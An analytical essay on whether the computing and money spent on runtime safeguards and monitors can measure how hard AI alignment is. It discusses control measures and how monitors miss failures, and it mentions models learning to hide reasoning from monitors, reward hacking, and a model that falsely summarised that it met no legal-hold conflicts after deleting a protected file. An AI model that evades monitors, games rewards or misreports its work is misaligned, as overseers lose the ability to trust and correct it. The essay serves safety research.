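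In November 2026, OpenAI said that the balance between these layers changes as a model moves from training to release. During training, when alignment is less certain, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a model can do. Once the model has broader access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. This supports the view that much of the monitoring is a response to uncertainty about alignment. But OpenAI still monitors its most advanced models in most deployments, so it evidently doesn't consider its evidence of alignment at release strong enough to do without monitors.

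OpenAI applies similar reasoning to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a statement dated 28 September 2026. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk, as in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complexity.

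The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines have three pillars: alignment training, containment and monitoring. As a first line of defence, developers should avoid rewarding a model for reward hacking, or earning a high score in an unintended way. For containment, they should use versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandboxes and find gaps. For monitoring, they should run a live system that misses few misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and can pause training automatically.

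One of the guidelines limits alignment training to keep monitoring useful. OpenAI recommends hiding a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that score its work. A grader that could read the reasoning might catch more bad behaviour, but a model that loses reward for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide that reasoning from monitors too.

All three pillars concern the model's own behaviour, so their costs count as alignment and verification costs. The guidelines do not cover deployment, when customers can misuse the model, so they leave open how OpenAI would classify the cost of a customer-facing weapons classifier. A safety case is largely a verification cost, since staff have to gather the evidence and the training run has to wait for it.

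Anthropic separates alignment from misuse prevention in more than one way. Its launch announcement for Fable 5 describes the classifiers as systems that detect potential misuse, but it also counts cooperation with misuse as misalignment. The Opus 5 system card covers the model's responses to harmful requests in a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, malicious use of coding agents in a chapter on agentic safety, and cooperation with misuse in the alignment assessment. All three chapters test whether the model will help someone do harm, so someone sorting costs by chapter could put the same classifier under any of them.

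## Should running costs count in a measure of how hard alignment is?

Developers publish few numbers that bear on how hard alignment is, and the computing that safeguards use is one of them. Whether it is reasonable to treat a rising percentage as a sign that alignment is getting harder, and a falling one as a sign that it is getting easier, depends on what people need a measure of difficulty for.

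### What the measure is for

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how hard it will be to build advanced AI that poses little risk to people. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. In the first, Anthropic planned to reduce near-term harms; in the second, to find safe ways to train powerful systems; and in the third, to gather evidence that the world should stop developing them. One of its top priorities was therefore to find out which scenario is true.

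Sammy Martin's *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) divides the same range into ten levels, by the technique that would be enough to align a sufficiently powerful system. At level 2, training on human feedback is enough. Level 6 requires tools that examine the model's internal workings, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. Martin wants the scale to guide research priorities, spending and policy. Someone who expects level 2 should improve human feedback, while someone who expects level 7 may think that this mostly hides problems. A useful measure therefore has to help predict whether current methods will keep working on stronger systems.

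Martin's definitions leave it unclear whether running costs count towards alignment difficulty. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), he defined difficulty as the "degree of complexity and effort required" to guide a system's behaviour, objectives and decisions well enough to reduce the risks from unaligned AI. A monitor that halts an agent guides its behaviour but does not change its objectives. The 2024 article more specifically equates difficulty with the amount and complexity of feedback a system needs to do a given task as intended. On this account, alignment is easy if a much more capable system needs only a little more feedback. A monitor that runs after release would count only if the developer used its findings for further training.

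### Why running costs seem to belong

Common definitions of the alignment tax support counting running costs. LessWrong's definition includes extra computing without limiting it to training, and Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* starts from "any additional cost" of aligning a system and converts lost performance into inference computing. But the size of the tax depends on more than how hard alignment is, just as the price of a bridge depends on wages and the cost of steel as well as the width of the river.

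A better argument is that developers can often fix the same fault either in training or at runtime. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger cloud model. In one task, the small model went through ten files that the cloud model wanted to delete. The seventh was under a legal hold, which forbids deletion. In half of the tests, the third file had also been on hold, but someone had lifted the hold, so deleting it was correct. Models that had deleted the third file were more likely to delete the seventh too. Across this and two similar tasks, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1% for Nemotron-3.5, the most affected of 13 models.

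Judging each deletion again without the history helps, but it needs another model call for every item the small model releases. The researchers instead trained the small models on the decisions of a model that rarely made the mistake. That brought the share of safe runs to nearly 100% in every model they trained, and the trained models need no extra text or calls when they run.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the training costs $500 and each re-check costs a tenth of a cent. Training becomes cheaper after 500,000 releases. If a measure of difficulty covers only training, the re-check seems to fix the fault for free, and developers can make alignment look easier by moving work from training to runtime. If the measure covers only running costs, they can make it look easier by moving work from runtime to training.

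Training and runtime checks are not perfect substitutes, because trained behaviour is harder to change. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) notes that updating it means retraining and redeploying the whole model. *Safety Context Injection* adds that training may not keep pace with new jailbreaks. Developers therefore spend part of the money for runtime checks on responding faster to new problems, which they might want to do however well the original training had gone.

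If running costs count, running savings should count too. Leike reports that people on average preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the GPT-3 base model, which had 175 billion and got examples in its prompt. The smaller model needs less than 1% as much computing per token. Alignment training had made a far smaller model more useful, and a full account would have to subtract that saving. (The comparison did not include any loss from content restrictions.)

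The last argument for counting running costs is that the total cost determines whether companies adopt safe systems. A customer whose bill rises by 5% has no reason to care whether the money went into training or monitoring. This is a good reason to publish the total, but it doesn't make the total a measure of how hard alignment is, since what a company can afford also depends on its profit margin.

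### Engineering can cut the cost without changing the model

Anthropic reduced the computing used by its classifiers about 40-fold between its first exchange classifier and its production system, without changing what Claude was trying to do.

Other guards show the same pattern. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guard trained to weigh a safe and an unsafe interpretation of each prompt in its activations instead of in text. The guard can still write out its reasoning on request. It ran 19.4 times faster than the model it learned from and was more accurate in most tests. That speed-up is for prompts processed one at a time, so the saving on a busy server could differ.

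A simple instruction can greatly change how much delay a safeguard adds. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), guards that reasoned freely took 170.7% longer than guards that did not reason, which took 0.019 seconds. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the extra time to 34.9%. Because asking the guards to be brief reduced the delay almost fivefold without making alignment that much easier, the delay is a poor measure of how hard alignment is.

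*DT-Guard* (2026) lowers a guard's running cost by moving work from use to training. The guard learns from written reasoning during training and then outputs only labels. With 4 billion parameters, it outperformed several guards with 8 billion. The one-off training changed only the guard and not the model it protects, so dividing costs into one-off and recurring is different from dividing them into aligning a model and checking it.

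Someone who wants to count running costs can reply that the cost of alignment training is falling too, so falling costs are not a reason to exclude only running costs. OpenAI shortened its alignment process from nine months to three. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes a way to preserve a model's safety training when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. Preparing the data takes about 13 minutes on a single H100, a common AI processor, and developers can reuse the data for later tasks. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) improved a model's behaviour by adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to its training text. They got most of the benefit when they added the documents only in the last 10% of the base model's training.

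A commenter on Martin's 2024 article objected that AI could automate much of the work at the harder levels of his scale. Martin answered that his cost curve assumes no AI assistance, which he acknowledged is unrealistic. Any measure based on cost therefore needs a date and a list of the methods available at the time.

It may also be possible to separate the part of a cost that engineering can remove from the part that it can't. Young does this for the geometric alignment tax, which covers lost capability but no running costs. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so some safety and capability directions overlap only because space is short. If those accidental overlaps are random, the expected tax rate is approximately

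τ = τ₀ + m / d

Here d is the number of dimensions, m is the number of capabilities whose overlap with safety is accidental, and τ₀ is the part of the tax that comes from real connections between safety and capability. With m at 100, the second term is 2.4% for a model with 4,096 dimensions and 1.2% for one with 8,192. Young suggests plotting the tax on each task against model size to distinguish engineering problems, where the tax keeps falling, from real trade-offs, where it levels off.

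The same test would suit running costs. An overhead that stayed at 5% through several rounds of good engineering would be better evidence of a hard problem than a single measurement of 20%. It still wouldn't show whether the hard part was aligning the model or telling attackers from defenders. The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers has had one large fall, which is too little to show whether it has a floor.

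### Developers choose how much risk to accept

Two companies can run the same model and report very different overheads because one of them tolerates more harm. If a model causes harm in a share c of tasks, and the developer wants to reduce that to a target t, its checks have to stop at least

1 − t / c

of the harmful cases. If c is one in 10,000 and the target is one in 100,000, the checks have to stop 90%. If the target is one in a million, they have to stop 99%, which will usually cost more. The model is equally well aligned in both cases.

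The number of false alarms a developer will accept can also affect the running cost. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier, on 520 attacks and 520 harmless prompts. The classifier detected 92.12% of the attacks but also flagged 224 (43.08%) of the harmless prompts. A developer who could not accept that many false alarms would have to let more attacks through or pay for a better second check. The paper's own system let through 0.27% of attacks and wrongly flagged an average of 1.54% of harmless prompts.

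Developers could answer most of this objection by stating the safety target they are trying to meet. For example, they could report the overhead needed to reach a given rate of harm while blocking no more than a given share of harmless requests. Training budgets need to be reported against a target too, because a developer also has to decide when a model is safe enough to stop training and testing it.

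### Running costs grow with use

Suppose that a company spends $20 million once on aligning a model. It then spends $4 billion a year on inference, and its checks add 1%, or $40 million a year. The checks have cost more than the alignment work after six months. A second company has the same model and the same checks but spends only $400 million a year on inference, so its checks take five years to reach $20 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

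Over three years, the first company pays $140 million in total and the second pays $32 million. Alignment was no harder for the first company, which simply had more customers.

Dividing by use seems to solve the problem, since the checks cost both companies 1%. But the one-off work now causes the opposite distortion. Spread over three years of inference, the $20 million adds about 0.2% to the first company's costs and 1.7% to the second's, so alignment looks harder for the smaller company. In general, the total as a share of inference is

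r + F / Q

where r is the running overhead, F the one-off cost and Q the amount spent on inference over the period. Because Q is a fact about the business, any single figure that combines F and r will partly measure sales. Reporting F in dollars and r as a percentage avoids this. Leike's account of InstructGPT supports treating F this way, because he thought that most of its development cost did not depend on the size of the model.

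Whether alignment is a one-off or a recurring cost also depends on how long a model lasts. If a company spends $20 million aligning its first model, then replaces the model every year and repeats half of the alignment work each time, it has a recurring cost of $10 million a year after the initial one-off cost.

### A cheap check may be one that fails

A monitor that reads every task costs about as much when it catches nothing as when it catches everything.

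Low spending on investigations can mean that alignment is easy or that detection has failed. Suppose one company's agents misbehave once in a million tasks and its monitor detects every case. A second company's agents misbehave once in a thousand tasks, but its monitor detects only one case in a thousand. Both companies get one alert per million tasks and pay the same for investigations, although misbehaviour is 1,000 times as common at the second.

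Anthropic expected the same ambiguity in tests of its models. If its research succeeded, its models would seem aligned even on very hard tests, which could mean that the world was in either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic. It hoped to tell the two apart with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations.

Detection can fail without deliberate deception. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, every decision before the violation was correct, so an auditor looking for an earlier faulty step would find none. After deleting a file that was still on hold, one model wrote in its summary that it had encountered no conflicts with legal holds. Most of the models the researchers questioned judged the forbidden item to be allowed, so the false statement looks like an honest mistake. A monitor that relied on the model's summary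 would be cheap to run but would miss the violation.

Developers can test a monitor by planting violations and publishing the share it catches. This works for failures that people know how to imitate. Martin warns that the cost of verifying alignment rises exponentially along his scale of alignment difficulty. At the easy end, good scores on truthfulness and refusal tests are enough to verify it. At the hard end, even long, realistic simulations combined with interpretability may give false security. If so, catch rates would be least reliable where alignment is hardest.

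Better bookkeeping can correct for falling prices, different targets and growing sales, but not for failures that nobody detects. This is the most serious objection to using running costs to measure how hard alignment is. It also applies to training costs, because a developer who stops training when the model passes its tests will stop too early if the tests miss something.

### Three ways to keep the accounts

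Neither Anthropic nor Martin proposes a way to account for running costs. The comparison below covers three options, using invented figures in millions of dollars a year.

The simplest option is to combine running costs with all other spending on alignment in one total. This total shows what a safe system costs, and therefore whether companies are likely to adopt it. Separate accounts would divide the same spending among training the system to be aligned, verifying its alignment through tests and observation, and containing the failures that remain.

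| Developer | Instilling | Verifying | Containing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 5 | 65 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 50 | 65 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The total makes A and B look identical, although A spent most of its money on the model and B spent most on guarding against it. If both companies' sales grow tenfold, B's costs will rise much more. B also depends more on its monitors continuing to work as its models improve.

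A similar disagreement arose over Martin's scale. The researcher Stephen McAleese suggested plotting alignment difficulty on two axes, one for how hard the necessary tasks are and one for how complex the feedback must be. Martin preferred a single scale because people who expect one to be high usually expect the other to be high too. That reason does not apply to spending when checks can replace training, because a developer who spends more on one can spend less on the other. A combined total would not show how the developer divided the money between them.

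Separate accounts need rules for what goes in each. Classifiers that exist only to stop misuse should be left out of all three, at least if alignment means trying to do what the user wants. Martin (2023) argues that the risk of people misusing an aligned, transformative AI does not depend on how hard alignment was, so including those classifiers would add a cost that doesn't vary with difficulty. Some monitors both verify and contain, so their cost has to be divided. One rule would count the cost as verification for the sample of tasks needed to estimate the failure rate, and as containment for the rest.

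Even with these rules, the accounts show only what developers spend, which may differ from what they need to spend. Developer C's spending may be low because its model is easy to align or because the developer is careless.

The third option deals with that by measuring the least overhead needed to keep a given model's rate of harm at or below a stated target while blocking no more than a stated share of harmless work. The limit on blocking rules out meeting the target by refusing everything. Researchers can observe only the lowest overhead anyone has achieved so far, not the true minimum, so the figure will keep falling as engineering improves. But if they compare two models on the same date with the same set of safeguards, that progress affects both models and largely cancels out.

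The required overhead indicates how much misalignment is left in a particular model. To judge how hard alignment is, researchers would also need to know how much alignment work it takes to lower that overhead. Alignment looks fairly tractable for a given kind of model and harm if $20 million of extra training halves the checking a model needs, and hard if $200 million barely changes it. Researchers would then treat running costs as a result of alignment work, which is more informative than adding them to the cost of that work.

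### An experiment to measure required checking

Researchers could test this by training two versions of one model with different amounts of alignment work. This is a proposal, not a published protocol. Both versions would attempt the same tasks under the same range of safeguards, from no checks to a review of everything. At each setting, the researchers would record the rate of harm, the share of harmless work blocked and the computing used. They would need to identify harm without relying on the monitors, for example by using simulated tasks in which they know exactly which actions are forbidden. They could then compare how much checking each version needs to reach the same rate of harm.

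Suppose that, without checks, the version with less alignment work causes harm in 1% of tasks and the version with more causes harm in 0.1%. To reach a target of 0.05%, the checks have to stop 95% of the first version's harmful cases and 50% of the second's. Suppose also that a probe ranks tasks by how suspicious they look, and that a monitor has to read the top 20% to catch enough of the first version's harmful cases but only the top 2% for the second. If reviewing a task costs 20% as much as doing it, review adds 4% to the cost of running the first version and 0.4% to the second. A company that spends $4 billion a year on inference would then save $144 million a year by using the second version, so $20 million of extra alignment work would pay for itself in less than two months.

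The result would depend heavily on the target rate of harm. If the target were 0.1%, the better version would need no checks. If it were one in a million, checks would have to stop 99.99% of the worse version's harmful cases and 99.9% of the better version's, and both versions might need a full review of every task. Alignment work saves little checking until it brings the model's own rate of harm close to the target.

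In Anthropic's classifier research, Sharma and colleagues compared defences on a random sample of prompts from their red-teaming. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model trained only to be helpful, and about 14% against one that also had harmlessness training. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. To reach 0.5%, the classifiers would have to stop 96.9% of the successful attacks on the first model and 96.4% on the second. The harmlessness training would therefore have barely reduced the checking needed, at least against determined attackers.

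Tice and colleagues came close to running the part of the experiment that needs two versions of a model. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. In one version, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They gave each model scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the modified one chose it 9% of the time. On questions from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. The gap remained after both models received the same later training. With a prompt that asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

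Each of these training runs took about 20,000 H100-hours. The extra documents' proportional share was roughly 200 hours, not counting the cost of writing them. The models' average score across seven capability tests also fell by up to four percentage points. The proposed experiment would compare these one-off costs with any saving in checks.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the other part, in which the same safeguard runs on models with different amounts of alignment. Its method does not change the model's weights. As the model writes, the system compares several possible continuations and chooses among them with the help of a small network that takes the model's activations as input. It also tracks a safety budget, which shrinks with each unsafe step, and heavily penalises any continuation that uses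 up the budget. The paper proves that an ideal version of this method would be safe with a probability approaching 100%.

The method produced safe answers 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B, an unaligned model, and 100% of the time with Beaver-7B-v3, a model with safety training. The proposed experiment would instead measure how much computing each model needs to become equally safe. Researchers could get closer to that measurement by letting the system consider more continuations for Alpaca, or fewer for Beaver, until their safety rates matched.

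*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* placed one runtime system around several models whose own alignment rates ranged from 14.8% to 83.7%. For each model, the system caught attacks that the model had missed. However, the models would have differed in much besides alignment work.

### What could distort the result

Alignment work may change a model's abilities as well as its aims, and a less capable model may do less harm because it fails more often. Researchers would therefore have to compare versions that do equally well on ordinary tasks. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) addresses a related problem by separating the effect of safety training from that of size. In one environment, reinforcement learning made two base models of about 7 billion parameters exploit harmful opportunities about as much as the smallest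 chat models did, while some chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. The protection therefore came from the safety training and not from size alone. But the study found that the direction of the effect depends on the environment, so the ranking of two versions could reverse on different tasks.

More alignment work does not always produce a better-aligned model. Tice and colleagues also trained a version on extra documents about AI systems that behave badly. On some questions, this version started out worse than the ordinary model, but after both had the same later training, it chose the misaligned option less often. Two versions are therefore too few to show a trend.

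The choice of test tasks can hide harm. Tian and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B broke the rules in one of 192 runs when the earlier file was ordinary, and in 45 of 192 when it was a similar file that the model was right to delete. In a test without such files, the model would seem to need hardly any checking. As with false alarms, the measured harm also depends on whether researchers count per request or over repeated use. When Tian and colleagues sent the same request ten times in new sessions, the most affected model released the forbidden item at least once in about three-quarters of cases.

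The safeguards must suit both versions equally well, so researchers would have to retrain any probe for each version with the same amount of data and computing. Alignment training may remove the obvious failures first and leave the subtle ones. The better-aligned version would then cause harm less often, but the remaining cases would be harder to catch. The required overhead could therefore fall by much less than the rate of harm. That would be a real finding about the value of alignment work, but researchers would miss it if they assumed that a monitor catches the same share of cases in both versions.

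Rare harms would make the experiment expensive. At a target harm rate of 0.05%, a run of 100,000 tasks would contain about 50 harmful cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. At a target of one in a million, the same precision would take 50 million tasks for every setting. Researchers could instead use tasks designed to provoke harm, but the version with more alignment training might be better at recognising tests, which would make it look safer than it is.

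Finally, the experimenters would know the true rate of harm in their simulations, but a developer doesn't know that rate for a new model. A developer might therefore run the full set of checks on both versions even if the experiment showed that one needed only a tenth as much checking.
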